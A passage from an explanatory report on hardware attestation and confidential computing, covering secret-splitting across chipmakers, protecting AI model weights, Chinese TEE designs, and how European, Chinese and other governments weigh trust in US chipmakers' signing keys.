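Suppose, purely for illustration, that each chipmaker has a 2% chance of failing its users, independently of the others. A secret split between two of them is lost only if both fail:

0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004

Splitting then makes the user 50 times safer. Now add a 1% chance of an event that defeats both chipmakers at once:

one vendor: 1 − (0.99 × 0.98) ≈ 0.030

two vendors: 0.01 + (0.99 × 0.0004) ≈ 0.010

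The gain falls from fiftyfold to about threefold. A third vendor with the same weakness would hardly help, because the 1% risk would remain.

Several real weaknesses could play this part:

- **Memory encryption.** Intel and AMD both encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext under a given key. In 2025, WireTap and a related attack called Battering RAM exploited this to break Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, according to Slashdot's *Intel and AMD Trusted Enclaves, a Foundation For Network Security*. Intel's older SGX for consumer PCs varied the encryption at every write, but Intel discontinued it, partly because it was slow.
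- **The foundry.** TSMC in Taiwan makes AMD's server processors and NVIDIA's GPUs. Intel makes most of its own server processors, so an Intel and AMD pair largely avoids this risk, while an AMD and NVIDIA pair does not.
- **The law.** Every chipmaker and cloud provider in Signal's design is American, so one government has legal power over every company that holds a share.
- **The mathematics.** A method for breaking ECDSA would affect Intel's, AMD's and NVIDIA's reports alike.
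- **The customer's own program.** If she runs the same faulty code on both chips, an attacker can use the same mistake twice.

Choosing a vendor from another country removes the legal cause, but its product may be less secure, or the user may trust its government even less. Splitting the secret still helps in the latter case, because neither government could get it alone.

Supporting more vendors also takes more code, because a verifier needs separate software for each kind of report, as Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) point out in *TrustMee*. One widely used verifier, Trustee, treats Intel and AMD machines on Microsoft's cloud as different platforms from the same chips elsewhere, so it needs code for four platforms to cover two chipmakers. A flaw in the code for any of them could let an attacker take over the whole verifier. TrustMee reduces this risk by running each platform's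 code in a sandbox, which slows verification only slightly.

### Why large AI models are difficult to split

The developer's server already involves two chipmakers, but each one's chip handles her complete weights, so a failure by either chipmaker could expose them. If a secret were split between the two, an attacker would have to compromise both to recover it.

To split the model properly, she would need several servers to calculate with shares of the weights. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, and would grow to about 36 terabytes in CoVault's garbled form. Other methods enlarge the data much less, but the servers then have to exchange messages to multiply split numbers, and running a language model consists mostly of multiplication. TeeDAO adds less than 18% overhead to multi-party computation for machine learning, which already has a high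 overhead.

By comparison, NVIDIA's confidential mode slows an 8-billion-parameter model by less than 7% and barely slows a 70-billion-parameter one, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026). *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) compares the alternatives and concludes that TEEs are currently the only practical way to protect a running language model.

Some researchers have tried to use the GPU without trusting it. In a scheme called Slalom, the TEE adds random noise R to the user's input X before the GPU multiplies it by the weights W. The TEE then subtracts a value it calculated in advance:

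(X + R)W − RW = XW

This hides the input but still gives the GPU the weights. Other schemes shuffle the weights and keep the correct order in the TEE. To save time, some of these build their noise from a fixed set of secret patterns. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) shows that an attacker can combine information from repeated requests to defeat this protection.

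The developer could instead put half the model's layers on NVIDIA GPUs and half on another company's GPUs, if the other company offered comparable protection. Each half would still be readable on the chips running it. A thief could get the whole model only if both vendors' protection failed, but the chance of losing at least half of it would go up. NVIDIA also supplies most of the GPUs in AI data centres, so the developer would have few alternatives.

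With a small model, she could avoid GPUs. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) cites tests in which recent CPUs with built-in matrix hardware ran a 7-billion-parameter model inside a TEE at acceptable speed and for less money than a GPU. The CPUs could not move data from memory fast enough for a 70-billion-parameter model. Without a GPU, she would no longer have to trust NVIDIA, but the CPU's maker would remain a single point of trust.

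For a large model, she can at least split the decryption key, giving one share to an Intel server and the other to an AMD server run by a different company. She could have both servers require a TPM certificate from her own authority as well as the usual reports. A false Intel certificate would then not be enough to get the key. But once both shares reach the rented server, anyone who has subverted its processor or GPU can read the weights.

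## What has China built in place of US attestation?

Chinese companies have built several systems that isolate a customer's work and sign reports about it. Hygon, whose processors descend from an AMD design, and Huawei have the systems closest to ordinary commercial use. Each company certifies its own chips, so no American company can forge, revoke or withhold the certificates. The customer has to trust Hygon or Huawei instead, and both are subject to Chinese law.

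| System | What keeps the host out | Who certifies the hardware | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hygon CSV | Memory encryption, plus isolation hardware in the newest version | Hygon | In production |
| Huawei virtCCA | Arm's TrustZone | Huawei | Huawei supports it on Kunpeng server processors |
| Huawei Ascend NPU TEE | Isolation hardware in the AI chip | Huawei | Huawei presents it as a product feature |
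| HyperEnclave | A small hypervisor | The maker of a separate security chip | Ant Group's internal systems in 2022 |
| Penglai | A modified RISC-V processor | Whoever makes the chip | Research prototype |

### Why Chinese buyers want a domestic root

OpenAnolis, a Chinese open-source operating system community, lists the root of trust as one of four obstacles to confidential computing in China. In its white paper, the community says that data security rules and Xinchuang, the national programme to replace foreign technology, create demand for processors whose root of trust is under domestic control.

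Government purchasing rules also push agencies toward Chinese processors. On December 26, 2023, the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center published its first list of "safe and reliable" processors. It contained 18 models, from companies including Huawei, Hygon, Phytium and Loongson, and none from Intel or AMD. The Financial Times reported in March 2024 that agencies above the township level had to include the "safe and reliable" criterion when they bought computers. The ratings last three years, so the first ones expire on December 26, 2026 unless the center renews them. They cover security, the company's core technology and its ability to keep supplying the product, so a place on the list doesn't show that a chip's attestation works.

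The rules on AI chips have changed more often. In September 2025, two months after it summoned NVIDIA over the H20, China's internet regulator told large technology companies to stop ordering another NVIDIA chip designed for the Chinese market, according to the Financial Times. In November, Reuters reported that new state-funded data centres could use only domestic AI chips, and that centres less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips. In January 2026, Reuters reported that China had approved a first batch of NVIDIA's more powerful H200 for several companies. It is uncertain which of these restrictions still applied in December 2026, when the US Congress was considering its own limits on sales to China.

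Chinese researchers also argue for reducing this dependence. *Security and Development of High-Density Computing Power in China* (Wang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) lists supply-chain security among five main challenges for AI computing and recommends stronger domestic control of the industry.

Private customers in China can still rent servers with American chips. Alibaba Cloud's *构建异构机密计算环境*, a guide to confidential computing with more than one kind of chip, describes rented servers that combine Intel TDX with a GPU in confidential mode. The GPU is evidently NVIDIA's, because the guide refers to NVLink, NVIDIA's connection between GPUs. A Chinese company that rents one of these servers from a Chinese provider therefore depends on the same two American chipmakers as the developer in Paris.

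### SM2, SM3 and SM4

China has its own standard cryptographic algorithms, which are public and have become international standards. SM2 is used in place of ECDSA, SM3 in place of hash functions such as SHA-256, and SM4 in place of AES.

An SM2 key pair has the same form as an ECDSA one, Q = d × G, on a different curve. The signature itself works differently, partly because the signer's name becomes part of what it signs:

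fingerprint = SM3(Z ‖ message)

Z is an SM3 hash of the signer's name, the signer's public key and the curve parameters. Hygon's keys have names such as "HYGON-SSD-HSK".

Using SM2 instead of ECDSA gives limited protection against mathematical weaknesses. A general method for computing a private key from its public key would break both, although a method that exploited a peculiarity of one curve might not work on the other. The choice of algorithm also doesn't limit what a chipmaker can do with its own root key.

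Chinese industry standards encourage these algorithms but do not always require them. The Global Computing Consortium's *Technical requirements and evaluation methods for confidential computing platform* (2025) is a voluntary standard that Huawei, Phytium, Arm's Chinese affiliate and a major state bank's software centre helped to draft. It scores a platform out of 126 points and awards one point for each supported algorithm, Chinese or foreign, up to six points.

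Attestation is worth ten points and requires the platform to answer a fresh challenge with a report whose signature depends on a hardware root of trust. The standard recommends that this root have a certificate from an authoritative national security body, but it does not require anyone other than the manufacturer to hold a key or confirm that a chip is genuine.

The standard also lets a manufacturer choose between isolating memory and encrypting it, and treats the other method as optional. This suits the Chinese market, where Hygon started with encryption and Huawei with isolation.

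### Hygon CSV: a relative of AMD's SEV

In 2016, AMD licensed its first-generation Zen design to joint ventures with a Chinese partner, which led to Hygon's processors. The US government put Hygon on an export blacklist in June 2019, and AMD stopped providing new technology. Zen 1 had SEV, AMD's first system for encrypting virtual machines, but AMD did not add SEV-SNP until Zen 3, so Hygon had to develop later protections without AMD's help.

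Hygon calls its system China Secure Virtualization (CSV). Hygon's description for the Linux kernel, Jiang's *Documentation/arch/x86*, lists three generations. The first encrypts each virtual machine's memory with its own key, as AMD's SEV does. The second also encrypts the processor's registers when the virtual machine is not running, as SEV's successor, SEV-ES, does.

CSV3 adds isolation hardware that only Hygon's secure processor can configure. A protected machine gets its memory as follows:

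1. The host sets aside part of the server's memory when it starts, up to 80% of the total.
2. It hands some of that memory to the secure processor.
3. The secure processor maps the memory to the protected machine and manages the page tables, which record where each piece of the machine's data is.
4. The isolation hardware blocks any attempt by the host or another virtual machine to read or write it.

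AMD's SEV-SNP has the same aim but leaves the page tables with the hypervisor and checks each access against a table of page owners. Hygon's secure processor therefore does more than AMD's, and the protection depends more on its firmware. To share a page with the host, for instance to send data over the network, a protected machine has to send the secure processor a request through the host. The secure processor checks that the request came from one of two memory pages reserved for this purpose.

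Much of the software still shows CSV's AMD origins. Programs detect CSV and CSV2 by reading the same two processor bits that indicate SEV and SEV-ES on an AMD chip. But CSV3 uses bit 30, while AMD's SEV-SNP uses bit 4. Hygon's driver in openEuler, a Chinese version of Linux that Huawei started, passes its commands in a data structure called "sev_issue_cmd". Engineers with AMD and Intel email addresses reviewed some of the openEuler code that lets a virtual machine use CSV3.

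### Hygon's keys

The names in Hygon's *csv-rs 0.1.0*, a software library for checking reports, closely follow AMD's scheme from before SEV-SNP.

| Hygon's key | AMD's older equivalent | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Hygon Root Key (HRK) | AMD Root Key | Signs its own certificate and the HSK's |
| Hygon Signing Key (HSK) | AMD SEV Key | Signs each chip's certificate |
| Chip Endorsement Key (CEK) | Same name | Identifies the chip and signs the PEK |
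| Platform Endorsement Key (PEK) | Same name | Signs attestation reports |
| Owner Certificate Authority (OCA) | Same name | Lets the server's owner add its own signature |
| Platform Diffie-Hellman key (PDH) | Same name | Sets up an encrypted connection |

Hygon uses SM2 for every one of these keys, so a break of elliptic-curve signatures would expose its whole chain, as it would Intel's.

The root certificate comes from Hygon's website and is built into the library. AMD's root is not in the certificate chain, so AMD cannot revoke a Hygon chip or certify a fake one.

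An attestation report contains the customer's challenge, the measurement of her virtual machine and the rules under which it runs. The original format's signed fields don't include the firmware's build number, but newer firmware can report it, along with measurements taken after the machine started. Software support was still incomplete in December 2024, when the Hygon developer wojiaohanliyang (2024) noted in *Support attestation in Hygon CSV3 Guest* that the 6.6 kernel from OpenAnolis did not yet support attestation for CSV3.

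Hygon may still have a weakness that AMD fixed by making its chip keys change with the firmware version. Hygon's library requests a certificate using the chip's identifier but no firmware version number, which suggests the chip key stays the same after an update. It is unclear whether Hygon can compute the private keys, because its server could be handing out certificates that the company made at the factory.

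The same library checks reports from Hygon's DCU, an accelerator for AI and scientific computing. The chip endorsement key signs these reports directly, and its certificate leads to the same Hygon root. This makes Hygon more of a single point of trust than Intel or NVIDIA. A thief with Hygon's root key could forge the reports of both the processor and the accelerator, whereas one with Intel's would still have to obtain a report from a genuine NVIDIA GPU.

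CSV is in commercial use, including with the second, customer-controlled root that CNCF described.

### Huawei's virtCCA

Huawei's Kunpeng server processors use the Arm architecture. Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture would suit them, but chips with the necessary hardware were slow to arrive. *virtCCA* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) imitates it with TrustZone, an older Arm feature that divides a chip into a "normal world" and a "secure world". It runs entire virtual machines in the secure world, which phones use for small tasks such as checking fingerprints.

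1. Unchangeable code in the chip measures the first stage of the firmware, which measures the later stages.
2. The firmware reserves a fixed block of memory for the secure world and denies the host access to it.
3. It starts a small program called the TrustZone Management Monitor (TMM), which keeps the protected machines apart.
4. The host asks the TMM to create a virtual machine. The TMM copies the machine's software into the reserved memory and measures it.

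The block is fixed because TrustZone's memory controller can distinguish only eight regions. An earlier design kept moving data to stay within this limit, which slowed it down.

The customer gets a two-part report. The first part contains measurements of the firmware and is signed with an identity key that the manufacturer installs in the hardware. The second part covers the virtual machine, and the TMM signs it with another key, which the server generates when it starts. The first part also contains a hash of the TMM's public key, which links the two.

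Xu and colleagues write that an attacker who compromised the TMM still could not produce false reports, because the TMM has no access to the identity key. This claim seems too strong. An attacker who took over the TMM after start-up could use the TMM's own key to sign a false measurement of a virtual machine, and the genuine first part of the report would authenticate that key.

virtCCA also keeps the host out by controlling access to memory, and the design does not rely on encrypting it. Its threat model excludes attackers who can reach the machine. Intel and AMD exclude many physical attacks too, but the TEE.fail researchers at least had to work around encryption. On a virtCCA server without it, someone who could read the memory chips would see the customer's data directly.

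Xu and colleagues measured a slowdown of less than 29.7% for programs that transfer a lot of data. A version for older chips often ran faster than an ordinary virtual machine because it skipped some of the usual virtualisation work. Thirty-seven of the TMM's 41 functions work the same way as Arm's, so most of the software should carry over to future chips. Huawei (2025) says it will build the real Arm architecture into Kunpeng once the hardware matures.

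According to Kunpeng's manual *Remote Attestation*, customers can check a virtual machine against an expected measurement, which a published tool calculates from the machine's firmware and virtual hardware. To check the server's own firmware, they have to compare the report with a file of reference values from Huawei. The manual's example uses SHA-256 for almost everything and also gives one value in SM3, so virtCCA relies much less on Chinese algorithms than CSV does.

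### Confidential computing on Ascend

*ASCEND-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024), a study from Huawei's Zurich laboratory and ETH Zurich, proposed a design for Huawei's Ascend AI chips that, unlike NVIDIA's design, does not require trusting the host's processor. Ascend chips are neural processing units (NPUs), which do much the same work as GPUs.

Huawei now describes a similar feature in its products. The NPU has its own root of trust, based on the DICE scheme that Caliptra also uses, and signs a report of its identity and software. Isolation hardware stops the host from reading the weights or users' requests in the NPU's memory, and the NPU erases that memory before serving another user.

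Huawei adds a second layer that disguises the weights with secret factors tied to a particular NPU. Huawei reports a performance loss of about 5% when this layer protects both the weights and the data. Attackers have defeated some other schemes that disguise weights, so this one needs outside testing before a developer relies on it alone.

If the host does not need to be trusted, a developer who used Ascend would have one fewer chipmaker to trust. However, Huawei's recommended platform combines Ascend with Kunpeng, which Huawei describes as providing two hardware roots of trust. Having two roots would help if a flaw affected only one of the chips, but not against Huawei itself, since it makes both.

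Kunpeng's confidential virtual machines can also use a separate GPU. Zhang (2025) runs a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model this way in *在机密虚机中使用GPU搭配vLLM推理框架部署Llama2大模型*, a guide for Kunpeng developers.

### HyperEnclave and Penglai

*HyperEnclave* (2022), from Ant Group, the company behind the payment service Alipay, describes a TEE that needs only ordinary virtualisation features and a TPM security chip. A small hypervisor takes control of the machine and runs the main operating system as a guest. The TPM measures the hypervisor and signs the result, and the hypervisor does the same for the protected programs.

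Like Intel's SGX, HyperEnclave isolates single applications, and it can run SGX programs with little or no change. Its developers built it on standard AMD servers and deployed it inside the company. CNCF credits it with relying less on processor makers, but says its SGX-like model may be hard to combine with systems built for whole virtual machines.

With HyperEnclave, AMD no longer has to certify anything, so a government would gain nothing by compelling it to sign a false certificate. The processor still has to work correctly, though, and malicious microcode could defeat the hypervisor. The customer must also trust the TPM's manufacturer, and the TPM, like other separate security chips, is vulnerable to tampering with its wires.

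Penglai, from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, protects programs on RISC-V, an open processor architecture that nobody has to license. It modifies the hardware to protect individual pages of memory and to detect tampering across large amounts of it. The 2021 prototype could run more than 1,000 protected programs at once and protect up to 512 GB of memory. A Chinese company could build such a chip without permission from Arm, Intel or AMD, but the company would still hold the attestation keys.

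### How well has anyone tested these systems?

The Chinese systems have had much less public testing than Intel's and AMD's. Xu and colleagues, several of whom work for Huawei, evaluated their own design, as did the developers of HyperEnclave. Huawei reports that the Ascend platform's boot firmware and some of its management software have passed Common Criteria certification, in which a laboratory checks a product against stated security requirements. The certification is useful evidence about those components, but it does not cover the whole confidential computing system.

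TEE.fail broke Intel's confidential computing protections and Fabricked broke AMD's, but no well-known study has broken CSV or virtCCA. This is weak evidence that CSV and virtCCA are secure, because fewer outsiders have access to the chips and fewer have tried to break them.

Hygon's chips descend from Zen 1, which had both the flaw in AMD's microcode check and the weakness that let the Berlin researchers extract keys. Hygon may have changed the affected parts, but a customer should want proof. Replacing AES with SM4 would not by itself stop an attack like TEE.fail, because that attack exploits deterministic encryption rather than a weakness in AES.

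### A different state behind the root

Domestic attestation removes a real risk for a Chinese ministry, because the US government cannot order Hygon or Huawei to sign a false certificate. It can still restrict the two companies' access to manufacturing and design tools, but that would affect new chips more than the trustworthiness of existing ones.

Hygon's attestation still has a single point of trust, since a thief with Hygon's root key could do what a thief with Intel's could. The Chinese state also has legal power over the chipmaker, the cloud provider and usually the customer, and its intelligence law sets no clear limit on the help it can demand. A Chinese company that wants to protect its data from its own government gains no protection by moving from Intel to Hygon, and may lose some.

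A customer who distrusts both governments could split a secret between an American chip and a Chinese one, as TeeDAO does with Intel and Hygon. Pairing Hygon with AMD would be less effective, because a flaw that dates from Zen 1 might affect both.

It is unclear whether any buyer outside China relies on these roots. Open-source tools for checking CSV reports are available worldwide, so customers elsewhere could use Hygon's attestation if they could buy or rent the processors. Huawei offers attestation to foreign cloud customers. The European edition of Huawei Cloud's *Document Signature Verification* explains how to check reports from QingTian, Huawei's system for isolating customers' work, but names no customer. Huawei Cloud's own certificate authority signs those reports. A European company could use them to confirm which software was running, but it would have to rely on Huawei's assurance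 that Huawei could not read the data.

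## Which states and firms accept attestation from US chipmakers?

No government has publicly accepted a US chipmaker's attestation as enough on its own to protect its most sensitive data. France treats attestation as an extra layer of defence, Switzerland recommends it, and China is replacing the American chips. Governments outside China keep buying American processors, but this is stronger evidence of a lack of alternatives than of trust.

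| Position | Who | What they have said | What they buy or do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | China's government | Favours domestic technology | Lists only Chinese processors as "safe and reliable" for its agencies |
| One layer of defence | France | Attestation can't replace a trusted provider | Requires European-run clouds, which use American technology |
| One layer of defence | Germany | Foreign technology is a liability | Requires confidential computing for patient records |
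| One layer of defence | Switzerland | Use it wherever feasible | Has contracts with American cloud companies |
| Accepted, with their own verifier | Signal and WhatsApp | The hardware protects users from the operator | Each user's app checks the reports |
| Full reliance | Some blockchain networks, until 2025 | A valid report is enough | Admitted any machine that passed |
| No well-known position | The UAE, Saudi Arabia and India | Want AI under national control | Buy American AI chips in large numbers |

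### France's four attackers

ANSSI's *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) is the most detailed official assessment. The French agency sorts attackers into four types.

| Attacker | What they can do | ANSSI's view |
|---|---|---|
| Another tenant | Exploit leaks between machines on the same server | Ordinary virtual machines should be adequate, and confidential ones add a layer |
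| A malicious administrator | Alter programs before they start and read memory | Confidential computing helps, but doesn't stop targeted attacks |
| A physical attacker, possibly the provider itself | Read the memory chips and tap the wiring | Outside the vendors' threat model |
| The manufacturer or someone in its supply chain | Copy the private keys stored in the hardware | Outside the vendors' threat model, even if the attacker is a state |

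The fourth type also includes attackers powerful enough to coerce a supplier. A US agency that forced AMD to certify a fake chip would be one example. ANSSI says that stopping such an attack is not a stated goal of confidential computing.

Confidential computing is the only hardware protection on the market against a hostile host. But researchers have regularly bypassed it in the ten years since it appeared, so ANSSI considers it "not secure enough" against an administrator who mounts a targeted attack. The Fabricked attack, which became public six months later, supports this judgement because it needed only the software access that a host's administrator has.

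Buyers also can't rely on an official certificate. ANSSI has certified several trusted execution environments under the Common Criteria, but none that lets a remote user check what is running. When it published the paper, the Common Criteria had no standard set of requirements for such checks, and no laboratory had evaluated AMD's, Arm's or Intel's systems under the scheme.

ANSSI concludes that confidential computing cannot by itself meet section 19.6 of France's SecNumCloud scheme, which covers protection from non-European law. That section requires the provider to have its headquarters in the EU, and limits non-European shareholders to 24% individually and 39% together. Attestation doesn't change who owns a company, so an American cloud provider can't use it to get around these rules.

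ANSSI still advises users to turn on confidential virtual machines where they can, because these make some attacks harder. It advises users who expect active attacks from the host to attest every component, release secrets only after the checks succeed, and install the latest fixes. However, it says that users cannot attest every component of a confidential virtual machine on current clouds, because providers control some of the start-up code. It asks providers to publish that code or let customers supply their own.

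If the cloud provider's own key service holds the customer's decryption keys, she has to trust the provider again. A separate key service avoids this, but then her work stops if either company or the connection between them fails.

The advice for a developer who distrusts her provider is to switch to one she trusts or use dedicated machines in a building with controlled access.

### A French cloud built on Google's technology

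Eleven weeks after the paper, France approved a cloud that depends heavily on American technology. S3NS, a company that the French defence group Thales set up with Google, runs Google's cloud software in France. ANSSI's *Décision de qualification d'un service* (2025), dated December 17, qualifies S3NS's service under SecNumCloud for three years and states that the service offers protection from non-European law.

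Critics objected that a cloud built by Google could not be sovereign. ANSSI's director, Vincent Strubel, replied in January 2026 that every cloud provider relies on parts whose design and updates Europe does not fully control. Techzine reports that he called it "pure fantasy" to think only hybrid services such as S3NS have this problem. He described SecNumCloud as a tool for cybersecurity, not industrial policy.

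Strubel testified under oath to a parliamentary inquiry on April 30 that confidential computing is neither reliable enough nor widely applicable enough to remove the need to trust the provider, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 35* (2026). SecNumCloud therefore relies on the cloud operator, which must be European, to protect data from everyone else, and doesn't protect data from the operator itself.

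He also said that S3NS receives Google's updates continuously, and that French staff can read the source code and test each update before installing it. Strubel conceded that reading code does not reveal every flaw. He added that French administrations install Microsoft's updates almost automatically, with much less scrutiny.

None of this covers the processors. SecNumCloud has about 1,200 control points, but it does not certify the chips and has no direct requirement to prevent firmware backdoors, as security researcher Aurélien Francillon told Techzine. Google's source code is also no substitute for the closed firmware of Intel, AMD or NVIDIA.

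France won't let attestation replace a trusted provider, but it qualifies clouds that run on the same chipmakers' products. These decisions make sense as a choice about which risk to accept. A customer who trusts S3NS because of its ownership, staff and buildings does not depend on a signature from Intel, so a false certificate would not expose her data. Altered firmware still could, but someone would have to get it past S3NS and onto the server.

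Strubel accepts that Europe still depends on foreign suppliers. He argues that they can't switch off a qualified cloud, because they have no part in running it, but that the situation would quickly become untenable if Europe lost access to updates. The same applies to processors, because only the chipmakers can sign their security fixes.

French law has since strengthened demand for these clouds. In August 2026 a prime ministerial order made SecNumCloud compulsory for the state's most sensitive data held in commercial clouds (Boero, *La norme de sécurité SecNumCloud 3.2 devient obligatoire pour les données*, 2026). By September, two more services, from OVHcloud and Numspot, had qualified (LeMagIT, *SecNumCloud : le cloud public d'OVHcloud et l'IaaS de Numspot obtiennent la qualification*, 2026).

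### Switzerland and Germany

Switzerland's cybersecurity centre is much more favourable to confidential computing. It sees no technical security reason to avoid the technology and recommends it for security-critical applications wherever feasible and affordable. The centre also says confidential computing contributes to digital sovereignty by reducing dependence on cloud providers.

The Swiss and French agencies both say that users have to trust the hardware vendor, and both warn of attacks. They differ mainly on how much weight to give those attacks. Switzerland's NCSC described many of them as theoretical in May 2025, before WireTap and TEE.fail showed that cheap equipment could extract Intel's keys. It also reasons that a provider with no access to the data is not responsible for a breach. That holds only if the provider has no code inside the protected machine, but Eisoldt and colleagues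 found that every major provider controls critical parts of the trusted software.

Swiss purchasing doesn't depend on this advice. In 2021, long before the NCSC's paper, the federal government chose Amazon, IBM, Microsoft, Oracle and China's Alibaba to supply cloud services worth up to 110 million francs. The contracts show the government was willing to use foreign clouds for some data, but not that it relied on attestation.

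Germany has no single position. Its cybersecurity agency, the BSI, has worked with American cloud companies on ways to control their products, and it added confidential computing as a topic when it revised C5, a catalogue of criteria for auditing clouds. In a joint statement in November, ANSSI and BSI (2025) warned that growing reliance on non-European technology brings "significant liabilities" for security and sovereignty. The warning concerns dependence in general, and the BSI has not published a verdict on chipmakers' keys as explicit as ANSSI's.

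The strongest German endorsement is Gematik's requirement to use confidential computing for electronic patient records. The operators are also subject to legal duties and audits, so the records' protection does not depend entirely on confidential computing.

### How the European Union scores sovereignty

In October 2025, the European Commission invited bids for cloud services worth up to €180 million. Its Cloud Sovereignty Framework weights eight sovereignty objectives. The supply chain, including the origin of the hardware and its firmware, counts for 20% of the score, and legal independence counts for 10%.

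Strubel objects that exposure to foreign law is a yes-or-no matter, which a score can hide. By these weights, a provider with full marks for everything except legal independence would get

100% − 10% = 90%

and could still have to obey a foreign court. The Commission's answer is that buyers can also set a minimum level for each objective and reject any bid that falls below it. That meets the objection if the buyer sets the legal minimum high enough. The highest level allows no critical dependence on non-EU technology, so, taken literally, no cloud with American processors could reach it for the supply chain.

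*On ne rend pas un pays souverain* (Belfiore, 2026) reports that Clever Cloud, a company from Nantes, won a European Commission contract together with OVHcloud. The Commission is therefore buying cloud services run by European companies, but it can't yet buy an entirely European equivalent of the machines they run on.

EU legislation does not settle who should hold a processor's keys:

- **Cloud certification.** An early draft of the EU's voluntary certification scheme, EUCS, would have required protection from foreign law at its highest level. A 2024 draft dropped this. The French government has told the Assemblée nationale that it will stay fully involved in the negotiations.
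- **Cybersecurity Act.** In January 2026 the Commission proposed a revision that would let the EU restrict suppliers from countries it considers a cybersecurity concern. Strubel welcomed it for opening a debate on non-technical risks. Applying it to the United States would be a much bigger political step than applying it to China.
- **Chips Act.** The 2023 law aims for Europe to have 20% of world chip production by 2030. EU auditors reported in 2025 that the Commission itself expected 11.7%.

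Even if Europe reached the Chips Act's target, attestation might not change, because an Intel processor made in Europe would still have a certificate from Intel. The Commission has been preparing a second Chips Act and a Cloud and AI Development Act, but it is unclear whether either will deal with attestation keys.

### Buyers in the Gulf and India

Abu Dhabi's digital strategy for 2025–2027 sets aside 13 billion dirhams (about $3.5 billion) and aims to move all government operations to a "sovereign cloud". The emirate is building that cloud with Microsoft and the local AI company G42. The cloud is sovereign in the sense that its data and operations are under local control, but it runs on American technology.

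The Gulf states also need American permission to buy the chips. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain to buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 NVIDIA GB300 chips each, provided they met strict security and reporting requirements. These requirements were meant to assure the US government that the buyers would not misuse the chips. Neither buyer is known to have obtained a comparable assurance about NVIDIA's signing keys.

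India has bought American chips while funding its own. The government's IndiaAI Mission, which rents out computing power at subsidised prices, reported in 2025 that it had secured about 38,000 GPUs, many of them NVIDIA's. That December the state research body C-DAC presented DHRUV64, a RISC-V processor. Its two cores run at 1 GHz, while current server processors have dozens of cores running several times faster. DHRUV64 may suit industrial equipment and telephone networks, but it could not replace the processor in an AI server.

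These purchases are weak evidence that the UAE, Saudi Arabia or India trusts attestation from US chipmakers, because a government can buy a GPU and run it in its own data centre without ever requesting a signed attestation report.

### What sovereign providers promise

European providers mainly promise control over the company, its staff and the location of the data. Scaleway presents SecNumCloud as protection against the CLOUD Act and FISA. S3NS promises to run Google's services independently. Thales' *S3NS receives SecNumCloud qualification* says that S3NS's access to the source code makes detailed audits possible.

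Belfiore reports that a contract clause would give a European public body access to Clever Cloud's technical resources if the company ever came under non-European control. The clause addresses a weakness of small European companies, since an American buyer could otherwise acquire both the firm and its customers. The founder argues that delivering a black box does not make a country sovereign. The closed firmware in the servers is also a black box, and the clause has no effect on it.

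Customers often choose a provider for practical reasons. According to Futurum's *S3NS & Sovereignty*, Alice & Bob, a French quantum computing company that handles sensitive government-related data, chose the sovereign cloud provider S3NS for its SecNumCloud qualification, its compatibility with Google's ordinary cloud and the performance of its H100 GPUs from the US chipmaker NVIDIA. Alice & Bob had moved four of about 15 internal services and planned to finish by early 2027. Its complaints were about billing and having to rent the GPUs in groups of eight.

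The French state has also granted €20 million to Cloud Temple, Thales, Bull, Vates and the research organisation CEA to build a more domestic cloud and AI service for sensitive data by the end of 2028 (Loupia, 2026, *La France finance un consortium pour développer son cloud de confiance*). The sum is small for a European market in which Amazon, Google and Microsoft have a 70% share, a figure from the French MP Alexandre Loubet's question to the government, *Renforcer la souveraineté numérique de la France*.

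American companies instead promise that the technology itself provides sovereignty. The Confidential Computing Summit in 2026 advertised "the next era of AI Sovereignty", with speakers from Microsoft, Google and AMD. theCUBE Research, an analyst firm, finds this ironic because a company subject to the CLOUD Act can be "compelled to help unlock" the data. This criticism goes too far if the confidential computing works, because the cloud company has no key to hand over. It applies better to the chipmaker, whose help could defeat the protection.

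### Is sovereignty "broken" on both sides of the Atlantic?

On July 19, 2026, Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden took this dispute to an IETF meeting in Vienna. He was looking for collaborators to start a research group. Sardar (2026), in *Confidential Computing and Digital Sovereignty*, argues that current attestation fails both Europe and the United States:

- European sovereignty is "broken" because users have to trust chipmakers outside Europe and are exposed to attacks on the supply chain.
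- American sovereignty is "broken" because an attacker can relay a connection to anywhere in the world.

Sardar and colleagues found a flaw in several proposed ways of combining attestation with TLS, the encryption that protects web traffic. The flaw lets an attacker divert a user's connection to a different machine. An American agency might believe it was sending data to a server in Virginia when the server was abroad.

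Anjuna's *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* accepts the finding but argues that the researchers broke a particular protocol construction, not the hardware or remote attestation itself. Anjuna sells confidential computing software, so it has an interest in this reading, but the distinction is sound. Engineers can repair a protocol, and they can add signed evidence of who owns a machine, such as Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements.

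European users must trust AMD even when they have a perfect connection to a genuine AMD processor. This dependence is not a new attack, and no protocol can remove it. Calling confidential computing "broken" is fair for a ministry that wants protection from the US government, but too strong for a European hospital that mainly wants to keep a cloud company's staff out of its records.

Sardar also lists the scores the industry gave recent attacks on a ten-point severity scale. The TLS flaw got 7.5, Fabricked 5.9 and an attack on Intel TDX called TDXdown 2.5. WireTap and TEE.fail, two of the most serious attacks, are not in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, so a government buyer who checked only that catalogue would miss them.

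Canonical, which develops the Ubuntu operating system, had already published a more moderate view in *Sovereign clouds*, which says that confidential computing "does not negate trust. It narrows it." Narrowing trust is useful because even honest administrators make mistakes or fall for phishing, and some may receive orders from a foreign government.

Canonical suggests that customers can set their own rules for which hardware, firmware and "geographic attestation roots" to accept. But a European customer who rejected every American root would have almost no server processors left. Canonical also argues that a measurement proves very little if nobody can inspect what it measures, and calls evidence about an opaque system "not sovereignty". Canonical makes this point to promote open-source operating systems, but applied to the closed firmware in Intel, AMD and NVIDIA chips, it supports Sardar's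 argument.

### European processors

A European chipmaker with its own root certificate would address the European part of Sardar's complaint. Several projects are under way, but none has a replacement ready.

| Project | Design | Timing | Size or purpose |
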